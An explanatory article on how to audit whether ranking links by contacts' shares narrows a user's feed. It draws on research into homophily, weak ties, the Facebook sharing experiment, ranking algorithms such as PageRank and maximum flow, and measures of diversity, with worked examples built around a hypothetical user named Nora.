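# How to audit whether ranking links by what a person's contacts shared narrows what that person sees

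## Homophily, weak ties and the worry that social feeds narrow what people see

A social media feed is a running list of posts, many of which link to news articles, videos and other web pages. Some services order those links for each user based on which of the user's contacts (the people they are friends with or follow) shared them. This is called social link ranking.

A hypothetical user, Nora, is a nurse with 300 contacts. Most are colleagues, relatives and old schoolfriends, and a few dozen are people she met once, at a training course or a wedding. Together they have shared 200 links since she last looked, but she will only scroll through about 30. The service scores the links, partly by how many of her contacts shared each one and how often she deals with those contacts, and shows her the top 30. Does this ranking give her a narrower range of material than she would otherwise have seen?

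Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "otherwise" means. It could mean the same contacts' links in chronological order, links from strangers, or whatever Nora would have read with no feed at all, and the answer may differ for each. Sociologists also had good reasons to expect both narrowing and the reverse decades before anyone built a feed.

### Why contacts resemble one another

Homophily is the tendency of people to be connected to others who resemble them. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed about eighty years of research and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work, advice and even appearing together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people's networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. Homophily matters for feeds because, as they point out, whatever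 travels through personal networks, including information, tends to stay among similar people.

Group sizes alone produce some of this similarity. If 80% of the people on a service belong to one group and everyone picks contacts at random, about 80% of a majority member's contacts will be from the same group, compared with about 20% of a minority member's. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and they call any similarity above it inbreeding homophily. A majority user with 90% similar contacts is only ten percentage points above the baseline, while a minority user with 60% similar contacts is forty points above it, even though her network is more mixed.

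People's contacts can resemble them far more than chance would predict. In a national American survey that the sociologist Peter Marsden published in 1987, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the racial mixing that random choice would produce. Another team found that third-grade schoolchildren had two thirds as many cross-race friendships as chance would predict, and that this fell to a tenth by middle school.

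McPherson and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading "inbreeding" as a preference. The excess includes the effects of workplaces, clubs and other settings that bring similar people together, as well as correlations between traits. Nora's contacts may share her politics because they share her occupation and her town, even if she never chose a friend for their opinions. An auditor who finds that most of a user's contacts lean one way therefore learns little until she knows the make-up of the population they came from, and even then she can't conclude that the user wanted contacts who lean that way.

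### Two opposed predictions

The pessimistic prediction that social feeds narrow what people see follows from homophily. If Nora's contacts resemble her, the links they share will resemble one another and what she already reads. A feed that draws on those links will then narrow her exposure (the items that appear on her screen, whether or not she clicks them).

Public debate uses two terms for this worry, "echo chamber" and "filter bubble". In an echo chamber, a person hears mostly from people who already agree, because of who is connected to whom. A filter bubble is narrow exposure produced by an algorithm that selects items according to the user's past behaviour. *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) traces the research interest in echo chambers to *Republic.com*, a 2001 book in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about the internet's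 effect on group polarization. The survey credits the term "filter bubble" to a 2011 book by the activist Eli Pariser.

Alatawi and colleagues use a stricter definition of the echo chamber, in which members also exclude and discredit outside voices. In their account, contrary evidence can break a filter bubble but may backfire in an echo chamber, because members distrust the source. An auditor can learn from feed records whom Nora hears from, but not whether Nora distrusts everyone else, so a test of exposure has to use the looser definition.

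Both a person's contacts and the ranking algorithm can narrow what that person sees. Nora's contacts determine which links are available, and the algorithm picks from them. Mistaking one cause for the other leads to the wrong fix, since changing the ranking will do little for somebody whose contacts all share the same three websites.

The optimistic prediction is older than the web. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) defined the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity and intimacy between them, and the favours they exchange. Here, a weak tie means a connection to someone a person seldom interacts with. Granovetter reasoned from pairs of people to whole networks.

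If Nora is close to both Omar and Priya, they will probably meet, because each spends a lot of time with her, and will probably get on, because each resembles her. For the sake of argument, Granovetter exaggerated this into a rule that two close friends of the same person always know each other, at least slightly. A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two parts of a network. Under the rule, Nora's tie to Omar cannot be a bridge, because anything Omar knows could also reach her through Priya. Every bridge is therefore a weak tie (leaving aside people with a single close friend). A rumour that people tell only to close friends reaches the same people two or three times and stops spreading within a few cliques, whereas acquaintances carry it beyond them.

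Granovetter had some evidence for the value of weak ties. In a Michigan junior high school with 851 pupils, two earlier researchers had asked each child to rank eight best friends, then traced who could be reached through the rankings. They reached the fewest people through first and second choices and the most through seventh and eighth choices. Granovetter's own data came from professionals, technicians and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who found their job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% more than once a year but less than twice a week, and 27.8% once a year or less.

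Those percentages are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. A colleague pointed out to Granovetter that most of a person's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if every tie were equally useful. Granovetter conceded that he couldn't settle the objection without data on how many acquaintances people have. He added in the same footnote that if information flows in proportion to time spent together, strong ties should carry much more of it.

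A second reason for caution in applying the argument to feeds is that a tie's usefulness depends on its position in the network. The former colleague Nora never writes to knows everyone she knows, and so brings her nothing new. Granovetter proposed counting such ties with the strong ones. The number of seldom-contacted people in a user's network is therefore a poor measure of the variety of what they share.

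### Variety against volume

Nearly forty years later, Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) developed Granovetter's footnote into a theory in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*. They asked which contacts supply the most new information per unit of time, rather than per message. Weak ties bring more varied news but less of it. Close friends repeat each other, but they talk so much more that they may supply more new information in the same time.

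Their example compares two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two weak ties, who do not know each other and have no information in common. Each sends Alex *a* messages with no repeats, so Alex receives 2*a* new items. Beth has two close friends who know the same *n* topics. Each friend sends her *b* messages without repeating a topic. The first friend's messages are all new to her. On average, a share (*n* − *b*)/*n* of the second friend's messages will also be new, so Beth expects *b* + *b*(*n* − *b*)/*n* = 2*b* − *b*²/*n* new items.

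| Situation | New items for Alex (weak ties) | New items for Beth (close ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Each contact knows 4 topics; Alex gets 2 messages from each, Beth 3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex gets 1 message from each, Beth 4 | 2 | 4 |
| As in the first row, but half of what Alex's contacts know overlaps | 3 | 3.75 |
| As in the first row, but each contact knows 12 topics | 4 | 5.25 |
| As in the first row, but all topics change after Beth has heard from one friend and before she hears from the other | 4 | 6 |

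Alex comes out ahead only in the first row. Close contacts do better when they talk much more, when acquaintances overlap, and when there is a lot to know or the news changes fast.

Aral and Van Alstyne then tested the idea on e-mail from an American executive recruiting firm with 14 offices, where 87% of eligible employees agreed to take part. They had the text of the messages as well as the addresses, so they could measure how varied the topics in each recruiter's inbox were. When a recruiter's network became one standard deviation more diverse (roughly, when the contacts knew each other less), the number of messages per contact fell by 21%. More diverse networks brought more varied mail, but the total amount of new information depended far more on volume. A one-standard-deviation rise in messages per contact went with 0.35 standard deviations more new information, compared with 0.07 for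 the same rise in network diversity. Volume mattered more when contacts' topics were broad or changed quickly, as the model predicts.

Recruiters' e-mails to each other about job candidates are quite different from posts in Nora's feed. A recruiter chooses who receives an e-mail, and close colleagues tell each other more largely because they trust each other and know what the other needs. A link posted to a feed goes to everyone at once. The measure was also based on topics, so the result doesn't directly apply to political variety.

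Feeds, though, limit how many links a person sees. Nora sees about 30 no matter how many her friends post, so a link from a close friend takes the place of one from somebody else. If *a* equals *b* in the formulas above, Beth's total, 2*b* − *b*²/*n*, is always smaller than Alex's, 2*a*. Close ties' only advantage was volume, and they lose it when the number of items is held constant. If that carries over to feeds, a ranking rule that promotes frequent contacts should somewhat reduce the variety of topics a user sees, at least where close friends repeat each other. It also means that an auditor who counts the distinct topics a person met in a month and one who measures the variety within each 30 links can reach opposite verdicts on the same service.

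### The 2012 Facebook sharing experiment

E-mail records and surveys can show what came through which tie, but not what a person would have come across anyway. Finding that out requires withholding links, which Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues did on Facebook over seven weeks from August 2010 for *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (2012).

The researchers randomised pairs, each consisting of one user and one web address. When a friend's link was due to appear in a user's feed, the system randomly assigned some pairs to one of two conditions. In the feed condition, the link appeared as normal. In the no-feed condition, the user's feed never showed that address, even if other friends shared it later. The system withheld so few pairs that a typical link still reached over 99% of its potential audience. The experiment did not affect private messages, and the researchers dropped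 any pair in which the user clicked the link elsewhere on Facebook. The final data covered about 253 million users, 76 million addresses and 1.17 billion pairs.

Users who had the link in their feed shared it 0.191% of the time, compared with 0.025% for users from whom Facebook withheld it. Exposure made sharing about 7.4 times as likely. It also shortened the median gap between a friend's post and the user's own from 20 hours to 6.

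To compare strong and weak ties, Bakshy and colleagues counted each user's interactions over the previous three months with the friend who shared the link: private messages, comments, appearances in the same photograph, and comments on the same post. People were more likely to pass on a link from a close friend. Among users who saw the link in their feed, those who had received three comments from the friend were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. Among users who did not see it there, the ratio was 3.84. Close friends share the same pages to a considerable degree even without the feed, because they find them in the same places. Users would seldom have shared links from weak ties without the feed, and the feed multiplied sharing of those links the most.

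Weak ties post many more links than strong ties, so their total influence depends on more than the effect of each link. The researchers multiplied the extra sharing per link by the fraction of displayed links that came from friends of each strength. If, to use invented numbers, a close friend's link has twice the effect of an acquaintance's but acquaintances supply 80% of the links, acquaintances contribute 0.8 × 1 and close friends 0.2 × 2, or half as much. In the actual data, weak ties produced most of the spread by a wide margin on all four measures, even though a single interaction in three months counted a tie as strong. Granovetter's colleague was right about the abundance of weak ties, which the experiment showed to be a large part of why they matter.

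This is good evidence that a feed of friends' links can bring people things they would have missed. It doesn't show that such a feed widens what they see, because the study measured re-sharing and not the variety of topics or viewpoints on the screen. The study may also count a spouse as a weak tie if the couple had no recorded comments or messages. Most important for an auditor, the fraction of links from weak ties is a fraction of *displayed* links, which Facebook's ranking in 2010 had already shaped. Ranking close friends higher would reduce both that fraction and the weak-tie result.

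### Why similar behaviour does not show influence

People in the no-feed condition sometimes shared a link after their friends did, without having seen it in the feed. They also did so more often when several friends had shared it. In the sharing records alone, this would have looked like a link spreading from friend to friend.

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) estimated how much apparent contagion can mislead, using data on 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger and the launch of a mobile service called Yahoo! Go. Adoption appeared to spread between friends. The percentage of adopters was five times as high among adopters' contacts as among other users' contacts, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one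 adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as users picked at random.

Aral and colleagues then replaced the random comparison with a matched one. They paired each user who had an adopter friend with one who had none but had been just as likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics such as age, location, phone type and pages viewed. After matching, users with an adopter friend were about three times as likely to adopt as those without, down from nine times. Across their comparisons, the usual methods overstated influence by 300 to 700%, and similarity accounted for more than half of the adoptions that had looked like contagion.

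Even the remainder is an upper bound, as they acknowledged. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) explain why matching on recorded traits, however extensive, cannot be relied on to lower that bound to the true figure. They begin with the parental question of whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. You might jump because your friend inspired you, because you became friends on roller-coasters through a love of thrills that also leads you both to jump off bridges, or because the bridge you are both standing on is falling down.

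Suppose an unrecorded trait *X*, such as an interest in hospital funding, affects both whom people connect with and what they share. Omar shares an article on hospital funding on Monday, which is a sign of his *X*. Because he and Nora are connected, her *X* is likelier to be similar, which makes her likelier to share the article on Tuesday. Omar's sharing therefore predicts Nora's even if she never saw his post. Adding Nora's earlier behaviour to the analysis does not block this path, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear. A record of the part of *X* that drives sharing, or of the part that drives friendship, would block it. Shalizi and Thomas add that judging whether a data set contains either requires knowledge of the subject, and that statistical technique cannot at present settle it.

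Random assignment avoids this problem because chance decides who sees the link, and chance is unrelated to *X*. The 0.025% in the Facebook experiment is therefore an upper limit on the sharing that similarity alone would have produced, since it also includes any influence through e-mail or conversation. It is about 13% of the rate among people who saw the link, much less than the half or more that similarity explained at Yahoo. The two figures measure different acts, and people plausibly adopt a phone service for their own reasons more often than they happen on the very article a friend has just posted. An auditor should not apply a correction factor from one service to another.

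Suppose an auditor obtains reading histories and finds that Nora and her contacts read largely the same articles. The feed could have narrowed Nora's reading, or it could have had no effect and a few dozen nurses in one town could all have gone to the same local paper. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a record of what appeared on Nora's screen and a comparison in which the ranking differs while Nora and her contacts stay the same. Similarity between friends is not enough to show narrowing, which is a fall in variety relative to a stated comparison.

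### From everything shared to what a person clicks

The way to keep these causes apart is to follow links through the stages at which some of them drop out. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, did this for political news, comparing the mix of links at four points:

1. Everything shared: the links a user would meet if they came from people picked at random across the service.
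2. Shared by contacts: the links that the user's own contacts posted.
3. Ranked and shown: the links that reached the user's screen, which depends on the ranking and on how far the user scrolls.
4. Clicked: the links the user opened.

Homophily acts between the first and second stages, where an echo chamber would appear, while a filter bubble would appear between the second and third. In the last step, the user chooses what to click, although clicks also affect later rankings. In a feed that carries only contacts' posts, the second stage is also the candidate pool, the items the service could have shown at that moment. Nora's pool holds 200 links. Comparing the 30 she saw with those 200 tests the ranking. Comparing them with everything on the service tests the ranking and her friendships together, so a low score could come entirely from her friendships.

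## How links are ranked by what a person's contacts shared

An auditor testing how links get from the candidate pool to the screen starts by reading the ranking rule. The auditor needs to know whose shares the service counts, how much weight each share gets, and how the service uses those weights to order the links. Two services that both offer "what your friends are reading" can rank a link shared by only one acquaintance very differently.

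The simplest rule ranks links by how many of a person's contacts shared them. Sill, a link reader for the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon, uses this rule. Nieman Lab's *Remember Nuzzel?* (2024) describes how Sill lists the most popular links among the accounts a user follows, each with a label such as "Shared by 9 accounts". Nuzzel did much the same for Twitter until Twitter shut it down in 2021. *Sill's new view* (2026), by Sill's developer, Fisher, describes the default rule as a database query for the most common web addresses in a user's network over the past 24 hours. Large feeds such as X's now rank mainly by predicted engagement, but the effect of contacts' shares on a list is easiest to see with a plain count.

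Even a plain count of sharers depends on the user's settings and on how the software matches links. Sill's users can hide reposts or shorten the time window to three hours. Tracking codes, gift links and link shorteners can also give the same article several addresses. Fisher says that Sill's older software did not always match them. If six contacts share an article, three under each of two addresses, the list may show it as two entries with three sharers each, both ranked below a link that four contacts shared.

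Contacts' votes can also shape lists that look impersonal. On Digg, a news site popular in the 2000s, users submitted stories, voted for them, and could see what their friends had submitted and liked. Lerman (2007), in *Social Browsing & Information Filtering in Social Media*, examined 195 stories that had reached Digg's front page, which was the same for every visitor. Of these, 99 came from submitters whom more than 20 people had listed as a friend, and 97 of those stories had votes from people who had listed the submitter. Among 514 active users, those whom more people listed as a friend got a larger proportion of their stories onto the front page. An auditor who compares a personal feed with a "most popular" list should not assume that contacts had no effect on the popular list.

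### Two scores that are the same for everyone

*Social Ranking Techniques for the Web* (Nguyen and Szymanski, 2013) proposes three link-ranking methods that go beyond counting. Two adapt PageRank and HITS, web search methods that score pages by the links between them.

For PageRank, imagine a reader who starts at any account, moves to a random account among those it follows, and keeps going. Every so often the reader jumps to an account picked at random from the whole network, which prevents the walk from ending at someone who follows nobody. An account's score is the proportion of time the reader spends there. In symbols, the score of account *i* is

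*r*ᵢ = Σⱼ (σ*f*ⱼᵢ + (1 − σ)/*n*) *r*ⱼ

where *n* is the number of accounts, σ is the chance of following a connection instead of jumping, and *f*ⱼᵢ is one divided by the number of accounts that *j* follows if *j* follows *i*, and zero otherwise. A link's score is the sum of its sharers' scores, divided by the total for all the links under comparison. One celebrity's link can therefore outrank a link from fifty people with few followers. Nothing in the formula refers to the person reading, so Nora and a stranger get the same list.

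A score of this kind can disadvantage a minority's links for every reader at once, because if the group's members score low, so do the links that only they share. In *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021) used model networks to study who reaches the top under PageRank. They found that how fairly a minority was represented there depended on the combination of homophily and the minority's size.

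HITS scores links using only who shared what, not who is friends with whom. A person scores highly for sharing high-scoring links, and a link scores highly if high-scoring people shared it. Suppose four people each share the same three links, while five other people share only a fourth link. Each person starts with a score equal to the number of links they shared, which is three in the first group and one in the second. Each of the first group's links then scores 4 × 3 = 12, and the fourth link scores 5 × 1 = 5. In the next round, the people's scores become 36 and 5, and the links' scores become 144 and 25. The fourth link has the most sharers but ranks last, and it falls further behind with every round. HITS can therefore rank the links of people who all share the same things above a link that more people shared.

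### Two scores that depend on the reader

*Fast Incremental and Personalized PageRank* (Bahmani, Chowdhury and Goel, 2010), which tested its methods on Twitter's network, defines personalised PageRank as PageRank's random walk with every jump returning to one chosen user. Because the walk keeps restarting at that user, accounts a step or two away score higher than distant ones. *FAST-PPR* (2014) recommends the measure for social search because it gives more weight to content from nearby users.

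Nguyen and Szymanski's third method, maximum flow, treats the network as a set of pipes leading from the reader to the links:

1. Start with Nora, add everyone she follows, then everyone they follow, and so on. Nguyen and Szymanski suggest stopping after about three steps.
2. Give each connection a capacity of one divided by the degree of the account it starts from, which here means the number of accounts it follows.
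3. Add a point for each link, with a pipe of capacity 1 from every account that shared it.
4. Run a pipe of capacity 1 from every link to a common end point, the sink.
5. Find the largest amount that can flow from Nora to the sink. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters a point in between must leave it. Rank the links by how much flows through each.

A network of five people is small enough to work through by hand. Nora follows Omar and Priya. Priya follows Nora, Rosa and Sam. Omar, Rosa and Sam follow nobody. Omar has shared an article on hospital funding, and Rosa has shared a recipe.

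Nora's two pipes have a capacity of 1/2 each, and Priya's three have 1/3 each. Omar can pass his full 1/2 to the hospital article, so it scores 1/2. Priya could receive 1/2, but only her pipe to Rosa leads to a link, so the recipe scores 1/3. Counting how many of Nora's contacts shared each link would have given the article one and the recipe zero, because Rosa, who shared the recipe, is not Nora's contact. Maximum flow therefore adds links to the candidate pool as well as ranking them.

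Personalised PageRank ranks the links in the same order as maximum flow, but with a wider gap between their scores. If the walk has a 20% chance of restarting at each step, each visit to Nora leads to Omar 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4 times on average, and through Priya to Rosa 0.4 × 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.107 times. The hospital article therefore scores 3.75 times as much as the recipe, compared with 1.5 times under maximum flow. On a crowded list, this difference could determine whether a link from two steps away appears.

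Maximum flow also limits how much a crowd behind one contact can add. If Sam shares the recipe too, its score rises to 1/2, the capacity of the pipe from Nora to Priya. It stays there even if Priya follows a hundred more people who share it. This limit doesn't apply to direct contacts. If Nora follows eight old schoolfriends, each has their own pipe, so their shares of one link add up even if all eight first saw it in the same group chat.

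The largest total flow does not always determine the ranking. Suppose Sam shares a football report instead of the recipe. Priya can now pass on her full 1/2, with up to 1/3 through Rosa and up to 1/3 through Sam. The recipe could get 1/3 and the report 1/6, or the other way round, and the total would be the same. Which link comes first depends on how the software searches. Nguyen and Szymanski give no rule for choosing between such solutions. They expect many links to tie, and they break ties with PageRank or HITS, so tied links in a personal list follow the same order for everyone.

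### How far the personal rankings differed

Nguyen and Szymanski tried the methods on autumn 2011 data from about 2.5 million users of Google Buzz, a sharing service that Google later closed, and about a million Twitter users. From each network they took 30 of the most-shared links and 30 random ones, and ranked each set by PageRank, by HITS, and by maximum flow for four randomly chosen users. They then measured how many positions apart, on average, two rankings placed the same link.

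| Rankings compared | Buzz, popular links | Buzz, random links | Twitter, popular links | Twitter, random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank and HITS | 2.9 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Maximum flow, most similar pair of users | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Maximum flow, least similar pair of users | 3.2 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Two random orderings of 30 items place each item about ten positions apart on average, so PageRank and HITS hardly agreed on Buzz's random links. Both formulas look reasonable, but switching between them changed the rankings there more than switching users did.

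Ties make the figures for users harder to interpret. On Buzz's random links, one user had 14 of the 30 links tied for last place and another had 17. The user who followed 4,505 accounts had 23 distinct positions, while the other three had between 10 and 13. The largest gap, 6.7 positions, was between that user and one who followed 102 accounts, and part of it arises because the first user's positions run to 23 and the second's stop at 10. The personal lists also agreed at the top for popular links, where all four Buzz users had a Facebook link in first place.

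The test did not measure usefulness or variety, since nobody rated the links or counted the topics or viewpoints in each list. How much the lists differ between people does not show how varied each list is, because each person could get a different but narrow list.

### What users thought of contacts' votes

Chen, Nairn and colleagues (2010), in *Short and Tweet*, did ask users. They built 12 link recommenders for Twitter by combining three choices. The first was whether to take candidate links from the accounts a user followed and the accounts those followed, or from a list of links popular across Twitter. The second was whether to match topics against the words in the user's own tweets, against the words of the people the user followed, or not at all. The third was whether to add up votes from contacts' contacts. Recommenders that used neither topics nor votes picked candidates at random.

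Over three weeks, 44 volunteers marked the top five links from each recommender as interesting or not. The table gives the percentage they found interesting.

| Ranking | Candidates from contacts and their contacts | Candidates popular on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Topics of people the user follows | 53.1 | 35.4 |
| Topics of the user's own tweets | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Votes | 65.6 | 67.7 |
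| Votes and topics of people the user follows | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Votes and topics of the user's own tweets | 72.1 | 69.3 |

Votes had the largest effect, multiplying the odds that a link was interesting by 4.06 on their own, compared with 2.59 for topics from the user's own tweets. Together the two multiplied the odds by 4.94, less than half the 10.5 expected if their effects were independent. This overlap would make sense if people follow accounts that share their interests, because the votes would then already reflect much of the information in the topics. The source of the candidate links made no statistically significant difference.

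Each vote's weight rose with the logarithm of the number of the user's contacts who followed the voter, and with the logarithm of the average time between the voter's tweets. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people whom many contacts follow are more trustworthy, and that people who seldom post choose more carefully. But because the logarithm of one is zero, the formula, taken literally, gives no weight to a voter whom only one of Nora's contacts follows. People on the far side of a bridge, the kind of tie that Granovetter thought carried new information, are often in that position.

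Because the volunteers judged each link separately, five reports of one event could all have earned a "yes". Chen and colleagues expected local voting to "rule out minority ideas", but did not test this. One of four people they interviewed beforehand complained that the recommendations stayed too close to her existing interests. Chen and colleagues also warned that votes might work less well on Facebook, where people connect more out of friendship than for information, and that the strength of the tie might be a better guide there.

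### Why counting can narrow a feed more than homophily does

In a hypothetical example, a user has ten contacts, eight on the user's own political side and two on the other. Five links from each side are in circulation, and the feed has five slots. Each contact independently shares each link from their own side with probability 0.3 and each link from the opposite side with probability 0.05.

- A link from the user's side expects 8 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.5 sharers.
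- A link from the other side expects 8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.0 sharer.

The ten links together have an expected 17.5 shares, of which 5, or 29%, are cross-cutting (from the other political side). Homophily accounts for the drop from the 50% expected if the user had five contacts on each side. Ranking by expected count then fills all five slots with links from the user's own side, even though the difference in counts is modest, so cross-cutting links go from 29% of expected shares to none of the slots.

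In practice, a service ranks links by the shares they actually get, and with ten contacts, chance has a large effect. Sometimes three contacts will share a link from the other side while only one shares a link from the user's side. The following averages take into account all possible counts, with ties broken at random.

| What the auditor looks at | Cross-cutting part |
|---|---|
| All ten links in circulation | 50% |
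| Different links that at least one contact shared | 42% |
| Shares arriving from contacts | 29% |
| Five slots, ranked by actual count | 25% |
| Five slots, ranked by expected count | 0% |

For this user, counting narrows the feed only a little compared with the arriving shares, but much more compared with the different links in the pool. The 29% applies to a feed that repeats a link each time somebody shares it, and the 42% is the starting point for one that merges repeats.

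Luck matters less as the number of contacts grows. If Nora's 300 contacts were divided in the same proportions and had the same sharing habits, an average of 75 would share a link from her side, give or take about 7, and 30 would share a link from the other side, give or take about 5. Links from the other side would almost never reach the top five, even though her contacts would be no more alike than those of the user with ten. An auditor should therefore test accounts with many contacts as well as few. The number of slots also matters. With ten slots, all the links from both sides would fit, and the ranking would change only their order.

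In practice, contacts copy one another, which makes the counts more erratic, and some links have no political side. The mechanism still works whenever the ranked list has fewer places than candidates and most of the person's contacts tend to share the same things.

### Other ways to fill the same slots

Sorting by score fills a list with one kind of item whenever every item of that kind scores a little higher than the rest. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, explain this with an example from the Netflix researcher Harald Steck. Someone watches romances 70% of the time and action films 30% of the time. Each romance is more likely to match what they want, so a list that maximises the total expected value of its films contains only romances. But if the person will watch just one film, a twentieth romance adds very little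 to the nineteen already there, while a first action film gives them something to watch when they want action. The best list is exactly 70% romance under one assumption about how much the films vary in quality, and about 60% under another. People click on few of the links in a feed, so a feed ranked purely by score may serve them badly even by their own tastes.

One remedy is to draw links at random, giving each a chance proportional to how often contacts shared it. In the ten-contact example, with the expected counts as weights and no link appearing twice, about 1.7 of the five slots would go to the other side. However, *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods that match a list to a user's past interests, points out that matching can reduce variety for someone whose past interests had a single theme. Drawing in proportion to contacts' shares also passes on any homophily in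 those shares, so if all ten contacts shared only one side's links, the feed would show only that side.

A cap on links per outlet reduces the number of links from one viewpoint only if those links come from few outlets. Suppose the cap is two and there are five links from the user's side. If they came from two newspapers, at most four could appear, which would free at least one slot. If they came from five newspapers, the cap would change nothing.

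The effect of giving weak ties extra weight depends on who the weak ties are. Suppose the two contacts from the other side are the user's only weak ties, and each of their shares counts *w* times. A link from the user's side then has an expected score of 2.4 + 0.1*w*, and a link from the other side has 0.4 + 0.6*w*, so links from the other side rank higher on average when *w* is greater than 4. If four of the eight like-minded contacts are also weak ties, the expected scores become 1.2 + 1.3*w* and 0.2 + 0.8*w*, and no weight is large enough to put the other side's links ahead. Weighting also cannot add links that nobody shared.

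A service could also count separate circles of contacts instead of individual contacts. *The Strength of Structural Diversity in Online Social Networks* (2019) describes earlier research in which people's chance of joining Facebook depended more on how many unconnected groups their contacts there formed than on how many contacts they had. In the example, if the eight like-minded contacts all know one another and the other two know nobody else in the network, the eight count at most once, however many of them share a link. On average, a link from the user's side would then be shared by 1.04 groups and one from the other side by 0.94, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 individual sharers. This nearly closes the gap without the service knowing anyone's politics, but it relies on friendship groups dividing along political lines.

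### Concentration across a whole service

A simulation in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what popularity ranking does when many people use it at once. It modeled a network of 1,000 artificial users over 60 simulated days. Each feed showed ten posts, six from followed accounts and four from the whole network. One version put the newest posts first, and another put the posts with the most reactions first.

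When feeds showed the newest posts first, 93.2% of recent posts appeared in at least one feed, compared with 74.5% when feeds ranked posts by popularity. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every post is equally visible and close to 1 if a few get nearly all the views, rose from about 0.58 to 0.84. For accounts, it rose from about 0.33 to 0.72, and the accounts that already had the most connections gained visibility. The artificial users reacted at random, so the concentration came from the ranking rule alone, not from the quality of the posts.

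The simulated rule counted reactions from all users, not only a person's contacts, and the artificial users had no political side. The simulation measured how attention was spread across posts and accounts, not how varied each person's feed was. If a service showed everyone the same ten posts on ten different subjects, attention would be extremely concentrated, but each person's feed would still be varied.

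The links that contacts share can also differ from what is popular elsewhere. In *On Word-of-Mouth Based Discovery of the Web*, Rodrigues, Benevenuto and colleagues (2011) studied 4.6 million web addresses that people shared on Twitter in one week of April 2009. The most-shared sites and the web's most-visited sites overlapped by less than 30% at every list length they compared, from 100 to 1,000 sites. The second most-shared site, a music service called blip.fm, ranked 6,736th on the web. A fifth of the sites still supplied 95% of the addresses, and the comparison covers Twitter as a whole, not individual feeds. Even so, Nora's 30 links could be less varied than the 200 in her pool and still include sites she would not have found on a list of the web's most popular.

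## Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

Whether Nora's 30 links are narrow depends on what an auditor measures and what she compares it with, and either choice can reverse the conclusion. In one large study, search engines took people to a wider range of websites than social media did. In another, the political gaps between readers were larger for news found through search than for news found any other way. Both results can be right, because the first study counted websites and the second scored political leaning.

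### Share of cross-cutting links

The simplest political measure is the share of links with a political side that are cross-cutting. If two of a user's eight political links come from the other side, the share is 25%.

An audit's result can depend on whether it divides cross-cutting links by political links or by all links. Suppose Nora's pool of 200 links contains 80 political ones, 20 of them cross-cutting, and her screen of 30 contains 8 political ones, 2 of them cross-cutting. Cross-cutting links make up 25% of political links in both, but their share of all links falls from 10% to 6.7%. The share from Nora's own side also falls, from 30% to 20%, because the ranking showed her less politics of every kind. An auditor who divides by all links and looks only at the cross-cutting ones would report a narrowing that an auditor who divides by political links would not find.

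With more than two parties, the share also leaves out how the remaining links divide. Vendeville, Giovanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up echo chambers via optimal content recommendation*, studied 8,277 Twitter users whom experts had matched to the five main parties in the 2017 French presidential election. On average, 73% of the posts reaching a user supported the user's own party. They scored the diversity of each feed as

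Φ = *S*/(*S* − 1) × Σₛ *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)

where *S* is the number of parties and *p*ₛ is the proportion of posts supporting party *s*. The score is 0 if every post supports the same party and 1 if all parties have equal shares. A user who gets half of her posts from her own party and half from one rival scores 0.63. If the second half comes equally from all four rivals, she scores 0.86, although her own party's share is 50% both times. The average user scored 0.38. A feed made up entirely of a rival's posts would also score 0, so the formula measures balance and not agreement.

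### Entropy and the effective number of outlets

Most of what Nora sees has no political side. For outlets or topics, researchers often use Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the proportion of links from outlet *i*. Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks*, explain entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the type of an item picked at random.

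Suppose seven of ten links come from one outlet and three other outlets supply one each. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of outlets, about 2.6. This is the number of equally common outlets that would produce the same entropy. An even split among four outlets gives 2 bits, or an effective number of 4.

Entropy combines the number of outlets with how evenly the links divide between them. Other formulas combine the two differently. Competition lawyers use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Σ*p*ᵢ², which is the chance that two random picks come from the same outlet. Dividing 1 by this index gives another effective number of outlets.

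| How ten links divide | Number of outlets | Effective number from entropy | Effective number from the Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

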